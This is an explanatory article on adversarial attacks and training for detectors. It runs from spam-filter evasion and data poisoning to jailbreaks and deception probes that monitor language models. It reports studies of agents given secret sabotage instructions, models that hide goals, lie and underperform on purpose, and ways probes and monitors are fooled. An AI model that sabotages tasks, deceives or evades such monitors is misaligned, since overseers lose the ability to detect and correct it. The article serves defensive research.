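# Using adversarial attacks and defences to make detectors stronger and more adaptable

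## Detectors, attacks and the two uses of an attack

A detector is a model that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Spam filters are the oldest familiar example. Others detect malware, machine-written text, faked video, or attempts to get dangerous help from a chatbot. Each has opponents who keep changing an input until the detector misses it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these changes, called attacks, and of the defences against them. People who build detectors also attack them, both to find out where they fail and to train better ones.

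### From a score to a decision

The naive Bayes spam filter, for years the most popular kind, shows the mechanism with little mathematics. The filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and then adds up the evidence in a new message *x*:

$$s(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam. Each term in the sum is a weight for one feature, such as the presence of a word. The weight is positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter flags the message when *s(x)* exceeds a threshold *t*. A neural network computes its score in a far more complicated way, but it also flags the message when the score exceeds a threshold.

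Setting *t* means choosing between two kinds of error. The true positive rate is the share of unwanted inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tested a naive Bayes filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With a threshold that demanded odds of 5.5 to 1 in favour of spam, the filter missed 94 spams and wrongly blocked two legitimate messages. At odds of about 500 to 1 it missed 165 and wrongly blocked one. Sparing a single legitimate message let 71 more spams through, and the true positive rate fell from 80% to 66%. For this reason a fair comparison of two detectors holds the false positive rate fixed. (Where unwanted inputs are rare, even a small false positive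 rate can bury the true alarms.)

### What the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes an unwanted input so that the detector misses it but the input still does what the attacker wants. The result is called an adversarial example. The attacker looks for an altered version *x′* whose score falls below *t*, using only changes from a limited set, the capability set. The set is limited because malware has to keep running after the change and, as Dalvi and colleagues put it, a spammer will not alter his emails so far that they no longer help sell his product.

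How hard the search is depends on what the attacker can see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes several levels in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning:

- with full access (a "white-box" attack), the attacker has the model and its parameters, and can calculate which change lowers the score fastest;
- with scores only, the attacker submits inputs, reads the confidence scores and estimates that direction from them;
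- with labels only, the attacker finds out whether the detector flagged each input and nothing more, and has to feel along the boundary between flagged and unflagged.

Attacks that use only the detector's scores or labels are called "black-box", and those that use partial knowledge of the detector are called "gray-box". An attacker can also train a substitute detector and attack that, and the same attack often works on the real target. Biggio and Roli (2017) add in *Wild Patterns* that every attacker knows something about the target. For example, anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for and has some idea of which features it uses.

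Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (logistic regression on the same features) on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users, then disguised spam by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Without feedback from the filter, an attacker had to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. An attacker who could send about 62,000 test messages and see their labels needed 29. For the maximum entropy filter, feedback reduced the number from 149 words to nine.

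Few real attackers have full access to a detector, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case. Dalvi and colleagues made that assumption in 2004. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that it was unrealistic and asked how much an attacker can learn about a filter by probing it.

Evasion changes only the input to a detector, whereas data poisoning tampers with the training data so that the detector itself is faulty. NIST cites an attack in which spam padded with long runs of ordinary words enters the training set, and the filter then starts blocking legitimate mail. Retraining a detector on material that attackers have sent in carries this risk.

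### An attack as a test and as training data

An attack used as a diagnostic shows which inputs a detector gets wrong, including inputs that no ordinary test set contains. Of the two Hotmail filters, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both had a false positive rate of 10%. But with the best word list, it took only nine words to defeat the maximum entropy filter, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a detector's performance against the strength of the attack, because the detector that performs best without an attack may collapse under a weak one.

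A test of a detector's robustness is only as reliable as the attack it uses. Biggio and Roli recount how Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they concluded that the detector's nonlinear scoring rule made it robust. But their attack was suited to linear detectors. When other researchers built an attack that followed the slope of a nonlinear score, Šrndić and Laskov used it and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

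The other use of an attack is to help train the detector. Ordinary data leaves large regions of the possible inputs empty. A mail archive, for example, may hold very little spam padded with the vocabulary of office correspondence. An attack produces examples from those regions, and their labels are already known, because padded spam is still spam. Training on such examples with their correct labels is called adversarial training. Developers usually regenerate the examples as the detector changes, and in stricter versions they search each time for the worst change the attacker could make.

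Lowd and Meek tried a simple version of this on two spam filters. Their attacks had cut the amount of spam the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63% to 87%, depending on the word list, and had left the maximum entropy filter blocking almost nothing. They then used the same attacks to disguise the spam in a set of 5,000 more recent messages, added the set to the training data and gave it extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked between 0.15% less and 1.38% more spam under attack than the original filters had blocked without an attack.

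That is a striking result from a small change, but the test was lenient. The disguises in the retraining mail and the test mail drew on the same word lists, and the researchers chose the extra weight based on performance on test data. They called the experiment preliminary.

### Why it might work, and the main doubt

The case for training on attacks starts from the fact that training data does not settle which rule a detector should follow. Suppose no spam in the archive mentions a deadline. A filter could treat "deadline" as strong evidence of legitimate mail, weak evidence, or no evidence, and do about equally well on ordinary messages. Which of these filters is learned depends on the algorithm, in ways that have little to do with spam. The Hotmail filters had the same form and were trained on the same messages. But when Lowd and Meek put the filters' weights on a common scale, the most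 negative weight in the maximum entropy filter was almost five times the size of the most negative weight in naive Bayes.

Some of the available rules rest on incidental features, which go together with the right label in ordinary data but which an attacker can change without changing what makes the input unwanted. "Deadline" would be one such feature. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), concluded more generally that classifiers with excellent test scores may not have learned the "true underlying concepts" behind the labels. NIST more cautiously lists reliance on such features as a possible explanation of adversarial examples in vision.

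An attack exposes these features because it searches for easy changes that flip the decision. When the altered inputs are added to the training set with correct labels, a rule that relies on "deadline" starts to misclassify some of them. Training then shifts weight to the features that still separate the two classes.

This last step works only if some difference between them remains. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that calculated in advance how a spammer would alter each message and allowed for it. This is related to adversarial training but is not an instance of it, because the filter worked from a model of the attacker. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spams, while the attack-aware filter missed 93, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed with no attack. When the spammer could instead swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed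 408 and the attack-aware filter missed 164. The swaps had removed some of the evidence, and knowing the attacker's plan did not restore it. Both results are flattering because the filter had an exact model of the attacker's costs and strategy, while the attacker assumed that the filter would not anticipate the attack.

The main doubt about the argument is that the detector may learn only the attacks it was shown. The Hotmail result is consistent with this, since new weights for the words on those lists would be enough to produce it. The best-known early result on neural networks is also consistent with it, since the same quick method produced the adversarial images for both training and testing. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) reports that adversarial training reduced the error rate of Goodfellow's network on adversarial images of handwritten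 digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

A simulation by Dalvi and colleagues shows what can happen when a filter learns only from the latest attack. A spammer and a filter took turns responding to each other. The spammer added words that the filter counted as innocent, and the filter stopped trusting them once they became common in spam. The spammer then switched to other words. Once the old words no longer appeared in spam, the filter trusted them again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance kept swinging between two values, partly because each round's model was built only from that round's mail. Keeping earlier attacks in the training data might well break the cycle, but the filter would still have no examples of attacks that nobody had tried yet.

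Both explanations predict success against the attacks used in training. They make different predictions about a held-out attack, which is a kind of attack that the developer uses only for testing. Most of the early experiments did not include one.

### Three meanings of improvement

Papers often say that attacks made a detector "better" or "more robust", but these words cover at least three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

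The narrowest improvement is resistance to known attacks, meaning that the detector catches inputs altered in the ways it trained on. Lowd and Meek showed this clearly.

A more adaptable detector does better on new attacks, or on data that has changed since training. Data can change because opponents respond to the detector, but it can also change over time without any opponent, as when people start writing about new things. This second kind of change is called concept drift. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling drift do not allow for changes made in response to the detector. They also ran a small check on drift, training on the linguistics list and testing on a different collection of 1,431 emails. The attack-aware filter did only marginally worse than one trained on the new collection, but the same was true of the ordinary filter, so the check gives no evidence that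 preparing for attacks helped with drift.

Retraining on attacks can also affect clean performance, meaning performance on inputs that nobody has altered to evade the detector. The retrained Hotmail filters blocked 0.02% to 1.38% more unaltered spam than before. The newer retraining mail could explain this gain by itself, because it came from the same week as the test mail. NIST reports that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data. The same training run can therefore improve detection of known attacks, reduce accuracy on everyday inputs and leave performance against new attacks unknown.

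### From spam filters to safeguards on AI systems

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to the spam papers of 2004. In 2005 spammers began to put their message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. Biggio and Roli argue that designers should simulate attacks before they release a system, instead of only reacting to them. Both uses described above are part of this practice.

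Christian Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image-recognition neural networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. They expected visible changes to the objects, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that imperceptible ones were enough. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". The same pictures often fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training images, so the ordinary data probably steers separately trained networks towards the same weakness. A newly trained detector may therefore share the old one's faults.

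Szegedy's team saw that training on adversarial examples might help, but producing them was too slow. A year later, Goodfellow's faster method made adversarial training practical, but it did not end the problem. At a December 2018 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), the MIT researcher Anish Athalye described machine learning as strong in the average case and terrible in the worst case, and said that adversarial training had increased robustness only to some degree. Research on small image perturbations continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

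The target of detection has changed now that developers of large language models add technical protections against misuse. NIST describes attempts to get round those protections as a new and high-stakes class of attack. In one of its examples, a chatbot correctly censors a forbidden word in plain English but gives the harmful information when the user draws the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Spammers exploited much the same gap in 2005 by hiding their text in images.

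## Attacking an existing detector to find what it relies on

Before changing a detector, developers can attack it to find shortcuts. A shortcut is an incidental feature, like the word "deadline" in the spam filter, that the detector uses in place of whatever makes an input unwanted. Ordinary tests rarely expose shortcuts because test data tends to contain the same coincidences as the training data.

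Much recent work of this kind concerns deception probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a larger model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. A deception probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is lying. Probes take little compute to run, so researchers have proposed them as monitors for AI systems.

### How a shortcut gets into a detector

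In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a small game in which a language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the researcher cannot tell from the training data which of the two the probe tracks.

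Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example *x⁺* of the class the probe looks for gets a higher score than a random example *x⁻* of the other class (ties count as half):

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals until it lied in every rival conversation in the test. The probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on those rival conversations, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. Someone who trusted the first probe might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

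The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt states the bit outright, so the second probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. Even so, the first probe's low score was not evidence that the truth was gone.

### The diagnostic procedure

In most detectors nobody knows in advance which features coincide. The way to find out is to pull candidate features apart one at a time:

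1. Freeze the detector. Set its threshold on harmless inputs, at a false positive rate that its users can accept, such as 1%.
2. Run it on a set of unwanted inputs and record the true positive rate.
3. Change one property of those inputs, such as their tone, length or language, and check that the true label still holds. A translated lie is still a lie, but a phishing email without its link may no longer be phishing.
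4. Run the detector again and calculate the fall in the true positive rate.
5. Do the same for other properties and rank them by the fall.
6. Form a hypothesis about what the detector reads, then test it on a prediction that the first round did not cover.

One such prediction is that the suspected shortcut will trigger the detector when it appears in harmless inputs. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two published deception probes. The probes often flagged honest text that resembles deception, including sarcasm and speech in an assumed persona, which suggests that they respond partly to surface cues.

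The fixed threshold matters because AUROC can hide large differences. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a probe and a language-model monitor detected sabotage by an AI agent doing programming and system administration. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.976. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the probe caught 73% of the steps the agent took once sabotage had begun, and the monitor caught 35%. A detector can also fail without its AUROC changing. If sarcasm raised every score by the same amount, sarcastic lies would rank above sarcastic truths as often as before, but a fixed threshold would flag more honest people.

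### Telling a shortcut from a noisy measurement

A fall in the true positive rate may be chance. Suppose a detector flags 180 of 200 lies. After a change of tone it misses 24 that it used to catch and catches 6 that it used to miss, so the rate drops from 90% to 81%. With *b* new misses and *c* new catches among *n* inputs, the fall and its approximate standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

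which here gives 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. That is probably not luck. But if the researcher tried eight properties and this one came top, luck may have helped to put it there, and it deserves a second test on fresh inputs.

The test needs two controls, because even a real fall in performance does not prove that the detector relied on tone. The first is an unattacked control, which goes through the whole process except for the change in tone. If a language model rewrites the lies in a new tone, it should also produce a fresh set in the old one, because new wording alone can move the scores. The second is a random change of equal size, such as replacing as many words with neutral synonyms. If that lowers performance by 2.5 points, only about 6.5 of the original 9-point fall can be attributed to tone. If it lowers performance by 9 points, the detector is fragile in general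 and the test has not found a shortcut.

Gupta and colleagues show how much an irrelevant change can affect results in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Without such a control, researchers would attribute the whole effect to the bad examples. The measured rate of misalignment also ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues rescored one fixed set of answers with different judge models and cut-off rules.

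Retraining the detector in the middle of the test is another source of error. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) for the game with allies and rivals. With a new probe trained for each prompt, AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which could suggest that some prompts had inverted the model's representation of the truth. But a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them, so most of the variation came from refitting the probe. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations, though both had been perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

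### Pressure tests of deception probes

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, applied this kind of diagnosis to Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. For each model, Kumar trained a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last token of each answer. On held-out questions, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

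Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as answering like a pirate or a five-year-old child. Kumar tested eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each, and left the probes unchanged. Without a style, AUROC was at least 0.993. Averaged over the eight styles, it fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing.

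Kumar suggests that because the training pairs were all neutral in style, the detector could use any small difference in manner between honest and false answers, such as hedging or brevity, as a shortcut. A style instruction overwrites these differences, and larger models follow such instructions more faithfully. This is plausible, but the experiment has no control in which an equally long instruction leaves the style unchanged, so part of the fall could come from adding any unfamiliar instruction.

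Kumar ruled out one rival explanation, that the probes were measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word. The correlation between uncertainty and probe score never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value. When Kumar removed the part of the activations that correlated with uncertainty, the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

For the repair, Kumar added honest and deceptive answers in four of the styles to the training data and kept the other four for testing. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the 27-billion model. Set against 0.485, that looks like a rescue of the larger probe. But the repaired probe also read a different layer of the network, layer 34 instead of layer 27. Kumar reports how a probe without the added styles did at layer 34, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

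| Style (27-billion model) | Layer 27, neutral training | Layer 34, neutral training | Layer 34, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate (added) | 0.544 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Formal (added) | 0.482 | 0.876 | 1.000 |
| Robotic (added) | 0.429 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Poetic (added) | 0.487 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Shakespearean (unseen) | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike (unseen) | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
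| Slang (unseen) | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic (unseen) | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |

On the four unseen styles, the mean score rose from 0.485 to 0.921 with the change of layer and from 0.921 to 0.983 with the added styles. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the fragility, but the choice of layer appears to have mattered more. Neutral data would have been little help in choosing the layer, since every layer beyond the first 30% of the network scored above 0.996 on it. The robotic style did the most damage at layer 27 and almost none at layer 34, so a hypothesis based on the ranking of styles at layer 27 would have failed at layer 34. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the robotic style also differed between experiments (0.542 in one and 0.993 in the other), but Kumar offers the change of layer as an explanation only for the larger model.

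The narrower claim still holds because, with the layer held fixed, training the probe on four styles improved its detection on styles it had never seen, most clearly on sarcasm.

A different check raised doubts about what even the repaired probe detects. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers were in fact correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. If the original probe detected false answers, it should have scored these lower. For the 27-billion model it separated successful lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.000 and failed lies with 0.998. The probe seems to detect that the model is working under an instruction to deceive, whether or not it goes on to deceive anyone. (The check was crude, since it looked for the exact text of the right answer. One reply that correctly named World War II passed as a successful lie because the answer key said "WWII".)

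Training on more styles cannot settle this, because every deceptive example in the repaired data, pirate-style or not, still came with an instruction to deceive. Such a probe might still be useful for monitoring intentions. To find out whether it detects lying, researchers would need cases in which nobody told the model to lie.

The probes also did not generalize to other kinds of deception. For the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on a set of answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Retraining at the layer that suited the new task did not help on average.

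### Probes for sabotage and unverbalised deception

In October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, aimed for generality from the start. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half with a "knowing falsehood" (a statement that the model believes to be false) and half without. Many end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" They included all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first answer with an honest or deceptive reply, so that a probe could not infer the label from the word "Yes". They also controlled for length and number of messages. Where the model itself wrote some of the text, they included text from other sources so that a probe could not rely on authorship.

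They trained four kinds of probe on this data. The simplest averaged separate linear probes from six layers at a single token, and the second replaced each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two, which were the most expressive, combined information across the six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange.

In the main test, agents had an ordinary task and, in half of the episodes, secret instructions to also carry out a harmful side task. After each step, the researchers appended a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They scored the step by the difference in the probe's output between the answers "No" and "Yes". At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards. The same model reading its own transcripts as text flagged 30%. The researchers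 set the threshold using the test episodes, so a team that had to choose it in advance might not get a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

Kumar's finding suggests an obvious objection, that these probes too may detect the secret instructions and not the sabotage. But the test counted the steps before the sabotage began as negatives, although the agent already had its instructions. These made up 35% of the negatives for Qwen3.5-397B. A probe that only recognised the instructions would have flagged them, and its false positive rate would have been far above 1%. (Sabotage steps do come later in an episode than the steps before them, so position could still provide some help.)

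Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on falsehoods that the prompt had not requested. Language models developed in China sometimes give false answers about politically sensitive topics, and on all but the smallest model the probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. These falsehoods are closer to the natural deception that Kumar's data lacked. However, this version of the task is easy because the researchers used only the answers that a judge model placed at the extremes, which left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The honest answers for each model came from 2 to 22 questions, so a difference in topic may also have made them easier to separate from the false ones.

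It is less clear what made the probes general. They kept improving as transcripts were added, up to the full training set. But with the number of transcripts held at 15,000 or 39,000, drawing them from more of the 28 sources changed AUROC by at most 0.015. The variety within each source may already have been enough. Whether more expressive probes did better depended on the agent. At a 1% false positive rate on Kimi K3, the simplest probe caught 16.4% of the sabotage steps, and the better of the two more expressive probes caught 64.5%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest probe caught 45.6%, and the better of the other two caught 29.9%.

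Kumar changed one instruction at a time and found specific weaknesses, but tested only one family of models and only lies the models were instructed to tell. Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that probes can work on agents and tasks far from their training data. Their main tests changed many things at once, however, so it is harder to tell from them what the probes rely on.

### Choosing a repair

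A diagnosis can lead to new training data, a different input or a different detector. The right choice depends on where the necessary information gets lost.

New data is the right repair when the input contains the information the detector needs but two features coincide in the training set. To break the coincidence, the new examples must include the misleading feature in both classes. A common mistake when retraining on failures is to add examples from only one class. For example, if a probe misses sarcastic lies and its developer adds only those lies, the probe will learn to treat sarcasm as a sign of lying and start to flag honest sarcasm. Kumar avoided this by adding honest and deceptive answers in each style.

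No amount of data helps when the input lacks the information. Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated this with versions of the model Qwen3.6-27B that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One of them steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. When it denied having that goal, it was lying. When another version gave the same denial, it was telling the truth. For a detector that sees only the text of the denial, the two are the same input and get the same score, so on these cases

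$$\text{true positive rate} = \text{false positive rate}$$

wherever the threshold is. Retraining on the missed lies can only raise both rates together. A probe that read the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. (Activations may stop being a reliable input if developers train the model against the probe.)

A change to a detector's input can be much smaller than a switch from text to activations. Examples include moving Kumar's probe from layer 27 to layer 34 and rewording the appended question. On the smallest model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC on the sabotage task by up to 0.33.

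A different detector makes sense when the information is present and the training data is sound, but the current design cannot use that information. Training a more capable detector on the same data and inputs tests this. On Kimi K3, this raised AUROC on the sabotage task from 0.89 for the simplest probe to 0.98 for the expressive ones. The results on Nemotron-3 Ultra are a reason to run this test before adopting the larger design. Anthropic faced the same choice in production and redesigned the classifiers that guard its models against jailbreaks (prompts meant to extract forbidden help) after organised attacks on them.

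Sometimes the detector may not be at fault. Another of the hidden-goal models deliberately answered maths questions wrongly in English and denied it. The probe caught only 5% of these denials at a false positive rate of 2%, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether the model believed that it had the hidden goal when it made the denial. They placed an example of its own bad maths earlier in the conversation, and AUROC rose to 0.93 with the same probe. The example may have reminded the model of what it does, or it may have given the probe visible evidence to use. If the first explanation is right, some of the original denials were sincere, and retraining the probe on the missed denials as lies, as a developer might well do, would have taught it to flag a model that believed what it was saying.

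## Training a detector on worst-case inputs

A developer who repairs a detector by hand finds one misleading feature, such as tone, and adds training examples in which that feature doesn't predict the label. Adversarial training can automate this search. Before each update, an algorithm looks for the permitted change to an input that most increases the current detector's error, and the detector trains on the changed input.

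### The objective

Training a detector means reducing a loss, a number that is near zero when the detector is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

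The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards:

- *L(θ, x + δ, y)* is the loss when a detector with parameters *θ* scores the input *x* after a change *δ*. The correct label *y* is 1 for an unwanted input and 0 for a harmless one, and the change does not affect it.
- The maximum over *δ* in *S* is the inner step. Out of all the changes in the capability set *S*, it finds the one that raises the loss most.
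- The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data *D*.
- The minimum over *θ* is the outer step, which updates the detector to make that average as low as possible.

Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this kind to work by the statistician Abraham Wald from 1939 onwards. If the loss is small at the worst permitted change, it is small at every other permitted change, so no attack within *S* can succeed. This is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it holds only if the inner step finds the worst change, and it does not cover changes outside *S*. For images, *S* is usually a limit on the size of the change, such as how far each pixel may move. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reports that the overwhelming majority of attacks that add a disturbance to an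 image work within such a limit.

### The fast gradient sign method on a linear detector

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which carries out the inner step in a single move. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each coordinate. It then ignores the sizes, keeps the signs, and moves every coordinate by the full allowance *ε*:

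$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A two-feature detector can illustrate a full round of training. Suppose its weights are (2, −1) and its bias is −0.5, so its score is *s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5*, and it flags inputs that score above 0. The malicious input (1, 0.5) scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the detector flags it.

Suppose the attacker can move each feature by up to 0.4. The logistic loss for a malicious input with score *s* is *log(1 + e⁻ˢ)*, which rises as the score falls, so the attacker does the most damage by lowering the feature with the positive weight and raising the one with the negative weight. This gives (0.6, 0.9), which scores 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the detector misses it. FGSM is exact for a linear detector. Here it lowers the score by 0.4 × (2 + 1) = 1.2, the most any permitted change can. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial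 Examples*, a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% without the attack and 99% with it.

For the outer step, the detector trains on (0.6, 0.9) with the label "malicious". At a score of −0.2, it gives the input a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45 of being malicious, so it falls short of the right answer by 0.55. One gradient step at a learning rate of 1 adds 0.55 times the input to the weights and 0.55 to the bias:

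$$w \leftarrow (2, -1) + 0.55 \times (0.6,\ 0.9) \approx (2.33,\ -0.51), \qquad b \leftarrow -0.5 + 0.55 = 0.05$$

Neither weight has changed sign, so the worst case for the original input is still (0.6, 0.9). It now scores about 0.99, and the detector catches it.

Most of that gain, however, comes from higher scores for all inputs. The attack lowers the score by 0.4 × (2.33 + 0.51) ≈ 1.13, only slightly less than the 1.2 before. The score of the harmless input (0.2, 0.3) has risen from −0.4 to about 0.36, making it a false alarm.

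If a batch contains only malicious inputs, training can drive the loss towards zero by raising the bias without limit, so that the detector flags everything whatever the attacker does. Every batch therefore needs harmless inputs too, because flagging them raises the loss. The loss for a harmless input is *log(1 + eˢ)*. The harmless input (0.2, 0.3) has a score of −0.4, so the detector gives it a probability of 0.40 of being malicious. Its gradient therefore subtracts 0.40 times (0.2, 0.3) from the weights and 0.40 from the bias. Applying the gradients from the malicious and harmless inputs in the same step gives weights of about (2.25, −0.63) and a bias of −0.35.

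| Input | Score before training | After a step on the attacked input alone | After a step on both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, unaltered (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 2.13 | 1.59 |
| Malicious, worst case (0.6, 0.9) | −0.20 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Harmless (0.2, 0.3) | −0.40 | 0.36 | −0.09 |

After the combined step the detector gets all three right, though the harmless input is now uncomfortably close to the threshold. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, built every batch of *n* programs this way, with *r* malicious programs and the rest harmless:

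$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{r}\ \max_{\bar{x}_i\in\mathcal{S}(x_i)} L(\theta, \bar{x}_i, 1)\ +\ \sum_{i=r+1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, 0)\right]$$

Only the malicious programs go through the inner step. The harmless ones stay unchanged because their developers don't want them mistaken for malware.

### Projected gradient descent

The score of a neural network bends, so the slope at the original input can be a poor guide to what happens further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

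$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *α* is the step size and *Π* is the projection, which moves a point that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted point. On the linear detector above, with *α* = 0.1, PGD reaches (0.6, 0.9) after four steps, and the projection would undo a fifth step. PGD has no advantage over FGSM on this detector, because the slope is the same everywhere. On a neural network, PGD often finds a worse input than FGSM does. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random permitted point so that it doesn't follow the same path each time.

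PGD may still stop at a local maximum. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that their restarts could have missed isolated inputs with much higher losses.

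The outer step treats the altered input as fixed, even though changing the detector would change the worst input. Danskin's theorem shows that this still gives a valid direction for improvement, provided that the loss is smooth and the inner step has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, but in the experiments the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

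Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers this way. On handwritten digits, their network was right on 98.8% of unaltered images and 89.3% of images altered by the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Larger networks did better. The smallest ones learned nothing useful from PGD training and gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training had worked on them. A detector too small for the task could fail in the same way, by flagging everything or nothing.

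### How a weak search gives false confidence

During training, a developer sees the loss only on the altered inputs that the inner step finds. If the search misses the worst ones, the loss can be low while the detector remains vulnerable to them. The CIFAR10 network, trained against seven steps of PGD, correctly classified 56.1% of images attacked with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. A test with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by more than ten percentage points.

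The gap is much larger when the weak search also generates the training examples. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large allowance were not robust to PGD. They explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else.

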